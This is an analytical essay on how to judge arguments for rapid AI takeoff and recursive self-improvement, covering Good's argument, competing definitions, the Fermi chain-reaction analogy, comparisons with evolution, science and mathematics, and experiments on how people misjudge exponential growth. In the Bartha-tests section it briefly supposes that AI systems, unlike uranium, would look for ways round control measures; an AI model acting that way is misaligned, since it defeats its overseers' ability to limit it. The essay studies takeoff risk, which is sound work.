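# How to Assess Arguments for Rapid AI Takeoff Before They Are Tested

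## The claim and what it means to judge it untested

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A rapid takeoff would last months to a few years. The main reason to expect a rapid one is recursive self-improvement (RSI), a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. RSI may speed up, hold steady or die out. It becomes an intelligence explosion if, for a substantial stretch, each round brings faster progress than the one before. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion in AI or fully tested whether one would happen, but companies and governments still have to decide how seriously to take the idea.

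### Good's argument and its missing step

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He had already made the same jump in an IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), where he said that once a machine is good enough to set to work on designing a better one, an explosion will "clearly occur".

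Good's claim that the machine could build a better one is true almost by definition, but it doesn't establish that an explosion would follow. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good tacitly assumes the process can repeat, with each AI building the next. Simple arithmetic shows that even repetition isn't enough to produce an explosion.

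Suppose a machine with an ability of 100 designs a successor with an ability of 110, and each later gain is half the previous one. Ability then rises to 115, 117.5 and so on, but never passes 120. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, yet there is no intelligence explosion. Or suppose the gain stays at 10% per generation, but each generation takes twice as long to build as the last, starting from one year. Ten generations then take about a thousand years and raise ability to about 2.6 times its starting level. If each generation instead adds 10% and takes one year, the growth rate stays at 10% a year rather than accelerating.

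So the argument also needs the premise that each improvement makes the next one come soon enough, and be large enough, for progress to gain speed. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and eight co-authors make this point against Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026). They observe that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop stalls for lack of an input such as computer chips or data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the threshold at the point where a small gain in AI's research ability produces enough extra research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. That point isn't tied to any particular level of intelligence, so a machine could meet Good's definition and still fall short of the threshold if the remaining improvements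 were hard enough.

On his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith similarly describes the current debate as a race between ideas getting harder to find and AI getting better at finding them.

### Four claims

People who discuss rapid takeoff often run four claims together:

- AI will help with AI research.
- AI will do all of it.
- Progress will then speed up.
- The speed-up will last long enough to carry AI far beyond human ability.

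AI's help with AI research is well documented. Ord lists examples going back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks. More recently, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from under 5% before the preview release of its coding tool, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, but these figures are more than enough to show that AI now helps.

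Full automation hasn't happened. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". According to Noahpinion's summary, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that AI can automate only short chunks of the research process. The meaning of "all of it" is also somewhat unclear. Tom Cunningham's survey of the field's vocabulary, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), includes three milestones from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. At "adequacy", machines can barely keep a sector going with no humans in it. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the humans would. At "supremacy", removing the humans would raise productivity. If an AI company that had only reached adequacy handed all its research to machines, its progress could slow.

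Whether progress speeds up is therefore a separate question, and the evidence on it is partial. METR has measured an acceleration at Anthropic and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it, while people were still doing part of the work. Good's argument requires something stronger, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, where AI systems alone are enough to make progress accelerate, without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Nobody has observed this. Rising automation would not establish it either, because a field with diminishing returns might need more and more automation just to keep its present pace (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*).

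The least observed part of the claim is how far the process would go. Ord thinks the time needed for each cycle will probably hit a floor, after which growth would continue at a fast but constant rate and later level off. It could level off at the limits of intelligence, or much sooner, at the limits of current chips, neural networks, the available training data or the AI that started the process. An acceleration that ended slightly above human level would refute the claim that progress goes far, even though progress had sped up.

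AI could be dangerous even if only the weaker claims are true. If it made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring what human researchers would have needed a decade to achieve. Ord considers that dangerous, even though it isn't an explosion.

The four claims get mixed up partly because common definitions combine them. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for instance, define an intelligence explosion as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Under this definition, anyone who accepts that AI will improve itself and calls this an intelligence explosion has also accepted that the improvement will be fast and will go far beyond humanity, without an argument for either. The philosopher David Chalmers at least split Good's argument into separate premises when he restated it in 2010.

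### Why the definitions matter

Cunningham reviews nearly thirty publications, from Good's paper to mid-2026, and finds that most of their terms appear only in the publication that introduced them. The few that caught on have inconsistent definitions, so a forecast of "the singularity" could describe either a decade of very fast growth or something mathematically impossible. The economist William Nordhaus defines a singularity as economic growth above 20% a year, while in a paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, singularities involve unbounded intelligence or economic growth in finite time.

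The most ambiguous term is "recursive self-improvement." In a note on the economics paper, METR (2026) distinguishes its current uses. Some people apply it to any feedback in which AI models' capabilities affect how fast people improve them. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Still others, including Favaro and Clark, use it for AI that develops its successor without human help. Lermen notes in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term in 2008 in an older, narrower sense, to mean a single system that rewrites the algorithm it runs on.

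Two people can agree on every fact about AI companies and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. It began years ago on the loosest definition but hasn't begun on Favaro and Clark's. Clark has since used the term for both a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its own successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI labs compounds. Cunningham and colleagues avoid using it as a technical term. Ord keeps it and defines it as broadly as possible, including cases in which humans still do almost all the work and cases in which the gains quickly run out. Ord's definition is better for judging the claim in advance because it leaves open how the process ends.

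"Intelligence explosion" has a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, but Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field literally expects this to happen. The definition would exclude an AI that went from human level to vastly superhuman in a year and then levelled off, which most people who worry about an intelligence explosion would count as one.

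Takeoff speed also has more than one definition. AI Impacts reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it by duration, with a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test in 2018. Under his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise.

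Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, whereas the world economy was taking about fifteen years to double in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson wrote on the subject.

The two tests can also give opposite results. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes how this can happen by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest stands still. Total output then rises by about 1% in the first year, 9% in the second, 82% in the third and 450% in the fourth. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, though the growth rate of the AI part never changed. Conversely, an AI company might go from human-level to far superhuman systems in six months but keep them in-house, so that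 world output would barely change.

### Three senses of "plausible"

Someone who calls rapid takeoff plausible may mean that it can be described in detail without contradiction, that nothing known rules it out, or that it is probable. Each is a stronger claim than the one before. In much of the argument about takeoff, people defend one of these claims while others take them to be defending a different one.

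Suppose a founder whose company takes in $100,000 a year argues that it will take in more than $100 billion a year in twenty years, because its revenue will double every year. Her argument is coherent, and the arithmetic is right. Nothing known rules it out, since plenty of small companies have doubled their revenue in a year and a few large ones take in more than $100 billion. But if the company has an 80% chance of doubling its revenue in any given year, regardless of what happened before, then each doubling is likely but the chance of twenty in a row is only about 1%.

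The argument for rapid takeoff depends on persistence in the same way, although the 1% figure doesn't apply to it. Successive rounds of AI improvement may well be correlated, so that if the conditions for acceleration hold in one round, they are somewhat more likely to hold in the next. Analyzing the concept of an explosion won't tell us how strong this correlation is, because that depends on how AI research works.

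Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, in a passage that Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, quotes in *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY*. The century ended without one, which counts against Good's timing but does not test whether an explosion follows once such a machine exists, because nobody had built one.

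Recent work is more careful, but readers can easily overstate what it shows. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated how strong the loop is today. For acceleration to sustain itself, each one-unit rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common yardstick for AI models, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents, and think it has been rising. They think self-sustaining acceleration isn't happening now but may happen soon. METR adds that it "cannot rule out" an extended and rapid acceleration, which is a claim of plausibility in the middle sense and doesn't give a probability.

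For some purposes the middle sense is enough. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are, and recommend the same approach to advanced AI. A government can decide whether to write an emergency plan knowing only that rapid takeoff is possible and would matter, but it needs at least a rough probability to decide whether to halt an industry.

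### Evidence about something that hasn't happened

Watching the loop helps less than one might hope in judging whether growth will run away. Ord shows that the outcome depends on how the loop behaves over its whole course, because strong growth in one stretch can make up for weak growth in another. Measurements over a limited range are evidence, but they can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve.

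People therefore rely on several kinds of indirect evidence. They compare AI with chain reactions and other runaway processes, and psychologists have run experiments on how well people judge such comparisons. Physicists had to judge some nuclear reactions before anyone had set them off, and left a record of how they did it. Philosophers examine the argument premise by premise. Economists build models of the loop and estimate their parameters from data, and AI companies have begun to measure the loop within their own operations. Forecasters estimate when the outcome might occur and how likely it is.

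Much of this belongs to either the inside view, a forecast based on how the case at hand works, or the outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases. Someone renovating a kitchen can take the inside view by adding up the time each job should take, or the outside view by asking how long the neighbours' kitchens took. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with the new one to get a starting probability. The reference class is easy to pick for kitchens but harder for rapid takeoff, which could be grouped with past predictions of technological upheaval, earlier jumps in economic growth or ordinary improvements in software. The starting probability depends heavily on which of these the forecaster chooses.

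## Arguments by analogy: chain reactions and other comparisons

When no reference class seems close enough, people often reason from a single past case that appears to work similarly. They usually choose the nuclear chain reaction, which, like rapid takeoff, feeds on its own output and can go from almost no activity to runaway growth after a small change.

### How a chain reaction grows

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some escape or are absorbed by other material, and some split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions each fission causes.

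If k is 0.9 and 1,000 nuclei split, they cause 900 more fissions, those cause 810, and the chain dies out after about 10,000 fissions in all. For any k below 1, the total is finite and equals the starting number multiplied by 1/(1 − k), so it is 100 times the starting number at a k of 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. The machines described earlier, each of which gained half as much ability as the one before, had a k of 0.5 in this sense, so their gains added up to twice the first one.

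Each generation of fissions is k times as large as the last. The size stays constant when k is exactly 1 and grows exponentially when k is above 1, doubling in about 0.693/(k − 1) generations.

The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team crossed this threshold on 2 December 1942, with a pile of uranium and graphite in a court at the University of Chicago. They controlled k with rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Yudkowsky (2013) recounts in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that they drew out the last rod a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then levelled off, because k was still below 1. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later. Those fourteen doublings raised the level about 16,000-fold.

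The value of k during that run was only 1.0006. At that value, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. Most neutrons leave the nucleus at once and cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second, but about 0.6% emerge seconds later, as the fragments of the split nuclei decay. These few latecomers stretched the average generation to about a tenth of a second, and 1,155 tenths of a second is about two minutes. Had every neutron come out at once, with the same k, the pile would have doubled in about a second. (Yudkowsky puts it at a tenth of a second, which implies a generation time too short for a pile of this kind.)

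So k determines whether the reaction grows, and the generation time determines how fast. A training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes neutrons that go through ten million generations a second. With a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would double in about a ten-thousandth of a second. If each generation were instead an AI system that took six months to build its successor, the same k would give a doubling time of nearly 600 years. An AI feedback loop could pass the threshold and still be very slow, so models of takeoff have to include the length of each cycle.

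### What Yudkowsky takes from the pile

Yudkowsky first used the pile in a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might advance. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that a process that repeats the same step can still change abruptly. Adding one more layer of uranium, or withdrawing a control rod another foot, can move k, the neutron multiplication factor, from 0.9994 to 1.0006. At the lower value the neutron level settles down, and at the higher one it keeps doubling. It would therefore have been dangerous to assume that 57 layers would behave much like 56.

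He infers from this that steady change in a cause can produce an abrupt change in behaviour, and that understanding the mechanism is safer than extrapolating from the trend. Fermi knew about neutrons, so he could say in advance which pull of the rod would make the reaction keep growing, while someone who had only watched the earlier plateaus would have expected another one.

Yudkowsky's account of AI also has a counterpart to the late neutrons. Some improvements to an AI have to wait for new chip factories, while others, such as rewriting software or getting more existing computers, can take effect almost immediately. He calls an AI "prompt critical" if the quick improvements alone are enough to keep the loop growing. The Chicago pile was not prompt critical, because its k was only 0.9946 when counting just the neutrons released at once. The reaction could therefore grow no faster than the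 late neutrons allowed, which gave Fermi time to control it by hand.

Yudkowsky says he uses the pile only to start with a simple process before moving to a complicated one, and he doesn't offer it as evidence that AI will explode. A footnote in the 2013 paper reads "No argument by analogy is intended". He had already written in 2008 that a self-improving AI would not be directly analogous to a heap of uranium, because nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same code twice. He also doesn't think anyone understands intelligence well enough to make a forecast as exact as Fermi's.

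The 2013 paper describes three scenarios, one with k below the threshold of 1 and two with k above it. In the "fizzle", k is below 1 because each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing. For example, suppose the return on work is its logarithm to base 10. A million units of work then yield an improvement of 6, and adding those 6 units to the work raises the yield by less than three millionths of a unit. In the "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI speeds up growth gradually. In the "explosion", k is well above 1 even on short timescales. The analogy with a nuclear pile helps describe all three scenarios but gives no reason to favor any of them.

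One reader complained under the 2008 post that the story might favour the other side, because Fermi had made a precise prediction from a well-tested model, whereas Yudkowsky was warning Hanson not to trust his own model too much. Another reader replied that Hanson's model was a loose comparison between historical events and nothing like Fermi's physics, but agreed that without a mathematical model of AI the story could support only a claim of plausibility.

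Another limit on the comparison comes from a companion post, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), in which Yudkowsky describes a friend who buys a $10,000 bond and plans to spend the $500 it pays each year, so his investment doesn't compound. If he reinvested the payments at the same rate, his money would double in about fourteen years. Physics determines where neutrons go, but an AI company, like the bondholder, chooses how much to reinvest. It can put its computing back into research or sell it to customers, so k depends partly on that choice.

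### Two nuclear discontinuities

*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) distinguishes two sudden changes that the nuclear comparison could refer to. One is the change in a single nuclear pile as it passes the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the other is the jump in explosive power when nuclear weapons arrived. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent as TNT, and by 1960 it was five million times as potent.

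The analogy applies only to the nuclear pile, not to the jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons. That jump came from switching from chemical energy to nuclear energy, which is vastly more concentrated, with nothing in nature between the two. Chain reactions don't explain it, because older explosives used them too. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI to this switch.

The threshold, which she also considers, cannot be the main explanation for the jump. It might explain part of it, since a lump of uranium below critical mass makes no bomb and so there could be no weak nuclear weapons along the way. But physicists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear detonation. Even if the power of weapons had risen smoothly over that period, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The history of the bomb is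 therefore no reason to expect the first self-improving AI to be thousands of times more capable than its predecessor.

### Bartha's tests

In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha gives two conditions that separate a good argument by analogy from a mere resemblance. The first is a prior association, which is a stated connection in the familiar case between the features both cases share and the feature being inferred. The second is that there is no critical difference, which means the new case must have everything that connection depended on.

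Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure in rats by acting on a receptor in their arteries, and a doctor infers that it will do the same in people. The receptor supplies the prior association. The rats' fur doesn't matter, but the inference would fail if human arteries lacked the receptor.

The pile compares with AI research as follows.

| Test | Fermi's pile | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Prior association: what feeds back | Neutrons split nuclei, which release neutrons | AI improves research, which improves AI |
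| Prior association: why growth follows | Arithmetic, once k is above 1 | The same arithmetic, if k stays above 1 |
| Critical difference: successive rounds | Each fission is like the last | Each improvement has to be a new one |
| Critical difference: fuel | The run used a negligible share of the uranium | Easy improvements may run out |
| Critical difference: the governing law | Physicists had measured it | Nobody knows how k changes as AI improves |
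| Critical difference: obstacles | Uranium can't respond to a control rod | People and AI systems can look for a way round |

The analogy with the nuclear pile easily passes the test of prior association, because the connection between feedback and growth is explicit and exact. It fails the test of critical differences, because that connection assumes the multiplication factor k stays constant. In the pile, k stayed constant as long as nobody moved the rods, but in research it may change with every discovery.

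A small drift in the ratio between successive improvements is enough to change the outcome. Suppose each improvement in an AI leads to another that is 1.10 times as large, but this ratio falls by 0.02 every round. After five rounds the improvements are a third larger than the first one. Then they stop growing, and after eleven rounds they are smaller than the first, even though the ratio started well above the threshold of 1. If the ratio had stayed at 1.10, the improvements would have doubled in size about every seven rounds.

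k could also rise. Uranium doesn't get better at splitting uranium, but a more capable AI might get better at finding improvements, and growth would then be faster than exponential. Yudkowsky adds that the bricks in a pile won't push a control rod back out, whereas a rational agent tries to get around whatever limits it. So the failed test doesn't count against rapid takeoff. It means only that we can't use the pile to predict whether k will rise or fall. The analogy still supports the modest point that a loop of this kind has a threshold, and that crossing it can change the outcome without any large change in the cause.

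### Apes and scientists

Two other comparisons look more relevant, because both involve intelligence. They point in opposite directions.

One comparison is with the evolution of humans from apes. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky notes that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, yet differ greatly in ability. He guesses that one improvement led to another. Modelling other minds may have helped our ancestors to model their own, which may have supported language, which made politics possible and rewarded cleverness still more. The 2013 paper uses the same history to argue that returns on evolutionary effort didn't seem to fall steeply. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution didn't seem to need exponentially more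 effort to produce greater intelligence.

If that's right, it counts against the fizzle. But early humans didn't redesign their own brains, and Yudkowsky himself says that natural selection did not speed up, so this isn't an example of a self-improving loop. He calls the comparison of intervals "incredibly oversimplified" and notes that the cascade is a sample of one, produced by a process very unlike human thought. There is also a selection effect, because only a species that had made such a jump could ask about it.

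The prior association is also weak, because nobody has established how much of the gap between people and chimpanzees comes from better brains and how much from language and accumulated culture. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so large gains were easy once selection began to favor those skills. AI developers constantly aim at useful ability and would probably have made such easy gains already. On his reading, the ape comparison gives little reason to expect a jump in AI ability.

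The other comparison is with science. Scientists use the instruments, computers and statistical methods they invent to do more science, so science has been improving itself for centuries. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that science is the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, and that its progress has been roughly linear despite exponentially growing effort. The combustion case in Yudkowsky's paper rests on similar evidence from economic growth, which has been roughly exponential for many decades without becoming runaway.

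Yudkowsky replies that the scientific loop is incomplete. Agriculture, science and computers all brought gains, but people could not use those gains to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could use them to make equivalent improvements to itself. In Bartha's terms, this would be a critical difference if science progressed steadily because human brains stayed fixed.

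Science may have progressed steadily because of human limits that an AI wouldn't share, or because discoveries get harder to make as the easier ones run out, a problem an AI would also face. Both explanations predict the same historical curve, so we can't use the record of science to choose between them. The record does show that a self-improving process can run for a very long time without exploding.

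### Mathematics as a preview

The newest comparison is with mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that what happened to mathematics is about to happen to AI research. By his account, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve a high-school competition problem in 2024. They won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in autumn 2026 an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the seven most famous open questions in the field, in 88 hours. Earlier in 2026, Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030.

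A week after his essay appeared, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed only in October that nobody should expect a solution before 2050.

Patel thinks AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that AI research also has many such checks, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He thinks AI research may suit current systems even better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand things, while AI companies mainly want a method that works. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Many researchers had identified attention, its central mechanism, before the transformer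 paper appeared in 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the design two years earlier, so a tireless machine that combined known ideas might have found it sooner.

Unlike the comparison with apes, the comparison with mathematics offers a definite mechanism, but only for how work becomes automated. AI's mathematical ability jumped because companies kept training better models, not because each new theorem made the next one easier to prove. Even a perfect parallel would therefore show only that AI may soon be able to do AI research, and would leave open whether progress then speeds up. Patel expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. To support that, he needs a further argument about what the automated researchers would achieve.

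AI's success in mathematics has also misled people about its other abilities. In his interview *Grant Sanderson – AI and the future of math*, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, three years earlier whether winning olympiad gold would mean an AI could do anything a human can. Sanderson said it would be just another benchmark, and he was right. Patel accepts that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. His case depends on AI research being more like mathematics than like video editing.

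AI research differs from mathematics in that some of its results are slower to check. A computer can check a formal proof without any experiment. To learn whether a training method works on the largest models, a company may have to train one, which ties up scarce chips for weeks. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* places fields on a scale from deductive to experimental and predicts that those at the experimental end will resist AI longest. AI research is spread along much of that scale. Researchers can quickly check whether a program runs faster or whether a method works on a small model, though the small-model result may not hold for a large one. The comparison with mathematics is therefore useful mainly for work that can be checked quickly.

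Patel quotes a critic, Cindy Wu, who objects that most of the work lies in defining a measure that AI can't satisfy by cheating. He replies that plenty of general measures exist, such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. The relativity test would be hard to cheat, but each attempt would require training a new model. His argument about data is stronger. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The gains in data came mainly from improved filtering and synthetic text, which is work that machine-learning researchers already do and AI might take over.

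Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, raises the different problem of finding interesting statements to prove. More possible mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that proved each one in a microsecond would never reach the interesting ones by brute force. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without sorting through the bad ones. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do this or open up new fields, though he allows that it may quickly learn to. The corresponding skill in AI research, often called research taste, is choosing which experiments to run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that many people now regard it as the main limit on automation.

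Patel answers Ord that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that skill, and that working through mediocre ideas is much more valuable in machine learning than in mathematics. This is a fair reply about automation but less helpful for an explosion, because Patel himself describes the recent successes as low-hanging fruit, found by connecting existing ideas. Tao compared the Riemann proof to strip-mining, which takes all the fruit and leaves the land barren. He meant that mathematicians had learned little from it, but a backlog of unused ideas in AI research could run out in the same way. AI might work through years' worth of such ideas in a few months, and progress would look explosive while they lasted. Unless that work produced enough new ideas to replace the ones it used up, k would be below 1 and the burst would end.

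## Experiments on how people judge growth and analogies

Most people don't test analogies the way Bartha does. When they hear that AI might improve itself, an intelligence explosion seems either obvious or absurd to them. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on the judgements behind such reactions, including how people extrapolate growth, which past cases they find similar to a new one, and how likely they think a story is. People make large errors in all of these judgements, though not always in the same direction.

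### Exponential growth

In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on how people judge exponential growth. They showed people part of an exponential series and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value in 1979. Ninety percent gave less than half the correct figure.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* found that people correctly multiplied by a constant factor at each step, but the factor was far too small. Their estimates typically reflected less than a fifth of the true exponent. For example, a quantity that doubles every year grows to 1,024 times its original size in ten years. Someone who used a fifth of the exponent would multiply by about 1.15 each year instead of 2, and would expect the quantity to grow to only 4 times its original size. Showing people more of the series didn't help.

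People can extrapolate exponential growth more accurately when it is presented as a falling series, such as land per person instead of people per square mile. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, this presentation reduced the error considerably, and about a quarter of those who saw numbers got the answer right.

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, compared two descriptions of the same epidemic. They told one group that cases grew by 26% a day and another that cases doubled every three days. At either rate, just under a thousand cases would grow to about a million in thirty days. The median guess was 15,000 among the 115 people given the growth rate and 256,000 among the 111 given the doubling time. When the doubling time was eight days, the median guess was slightly too high.

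Wording alone could change someone's first reaction to an argument for takeoff. "AI research output grows 26% a month" and "AI research output doubles every three months" describe the same growth, but the second will probably sound much more dramatic. The choice of graph matters too. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extrapolated epidemic curves during the Covid-19 pandemic. Their estimates were furthest below the correct values when the graph had a linear scale and the epidemic was well advanced. They came close to the correct values on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth looks like a straight line.

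The error has practical costs. The economists Levy and Tasoff showed in a model of household spending that people with this bias underestimate how fast their debts will grow, so they spend too much at first and then have to keep cutting back. Nor do people know when they need help. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, found that what participants would pay for help with the arithmetic had almost nothing to do with how much it would help them. (Software developers have likewise misjudged how much AI speeds up their own work.)

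### A correction that worked, and its limits

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies with Americans recruited online in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

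In the second study, some participants first read three sentences warning them that many people wrongly assume steady growth, and that cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upward more, though still not enough. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number fifteen days ahead. One group first made four intermediate guesses, for dates three days apart. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who forecast only the final number. In both studies, the people who got help also supported social distancing more.

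The result is encouraging, because earlier researchers had found the bias very hard to correct. Lammers and colleagues suggest that people were more willing to learn because the threat was personal and constantly in the news. Takeoff is more remote for most people, so the same correction might work less well.

The correction also works only if the doubling continues. The United States had about 200,000 reported cases at the end of March 2020. Doubling every three days would have brought the total to 6.4 million by mid-April, but the actual total was still well under a million. Someone who applied the correction perfectly over those two weeks would have overestimated the total by more than a factor of six. Schonger and Sele note that most such growth runs into a limit, and that a curve that levels off may be a better model for the long run.

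In the experiments that gave a constant growth rate, anyone who guessed low had made a mistake, but in the argument about AI takeoff, people disagree about the growth rate itself. A sceptic who expects the rate to fall because ideas get harder to find therefore isn't showing exponential growth bias. A sceptic would show the bias by accepting that AI research capacity will double every three months for three years but picturing it ending up twenty times larger, because twelve doublings would make it 4,096 times larger.

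If growth were faster than exponential, as in an intelligence explosion, the error would probably be worse, since people in these studies did worse when growth was faster. But none of the studies tested that kind of growth.

### Totals and rates

People also have trouble with a simpler relationship, between a total and the flows that change it. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students at MIT a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of thirty minutes. All the students had taken calculus. 96% correctly identified when the most people entered, and 95% when the most left, but only 44% could say when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest.

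The store is fullest when the number of people leaving per minute overtakes the number entering, so finding the answer requires no calculation. But 29% of the students chose the minute when entries exceeded exits by the most. They seem to have assumed that the total rises and falls with the net flow, a shortcut that Cronin and colleagues call the correlation heuristic.

The researchers tried several ways of making the task easier. A shorter version with twelve minutes of data helped little, whether they presented it as a graph, a table or text. Replacing the store with a bathtub or two moving cars made no significant difference in a test of 47 undergraduates. In another test, the researchers told 32 students which answers were wrong after each attempt and let them leave early once they had answered everything correctly. On the first attempt, 16% correctly identified when the store was fullest.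 Of those who got it wrong, only 15% got it right on the second attempt.

*Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that the format of the test may have hidden what participants understood. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* reproduced the failure in an experiment with 400 people, but it also used the department store task, so it doesn't settle whether the format was responsible.

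The same confusion could distort a judgement about takeoff in either direction. Suppose a field has built up 100 units of research and adds 10 a year, until AI raises the rate to 100 a year. The total would be 200 after one year, reach 1,000 after nine, and keep rising. Someone using the correlation heuristic would instead expect it to jump tenfold to 1,000 at once and stay there, so they would overestimate the total for the first nine years and underestimate it after that.

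People make a similar mistake when they take "progress is slowing" to mean "AI is levelling off". If yearly gains in ability fall from 10 points to 8 and then to 6, ability is still rising and may pass human level before the gains stop.

### Which analogies come to mind

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 42 political science students how to resolve an imaginary international crisis. Some versions of the crisis contained irrelevant resemblances to particular past wars, and these changed what the students recommended. In a parallel test, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches, despite their expertise, gave imaginary players higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

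The samples were small, but the result is a reason to be wary of both sides of the takeoff debate. Describing a data centre as a reactor may make listeners think of a bomb, and describing AI companies' share prices may make them think of the dot-com crash. Neither description is evidence about whether AI research can accelerate itself.

In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) distinguished which cases people remember from which they consider good arguments, which Gilovich's experiments had not done. Thirty MIT students read 32 short stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk gives him some of her own, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

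About a week later, the students read new stories and wrote down any old ones that came to mind. One new story had the same plot as an old one but different characters. In it, a country survives a badly aimed missile attack, sells its attacker the computers it wanted, and wins a promise of peace. Another had similar characters but a different plot, in which an eagle gives a sportsman her feathers in return for a promise of peace, and he later shoots her with an arrow fitted with them.

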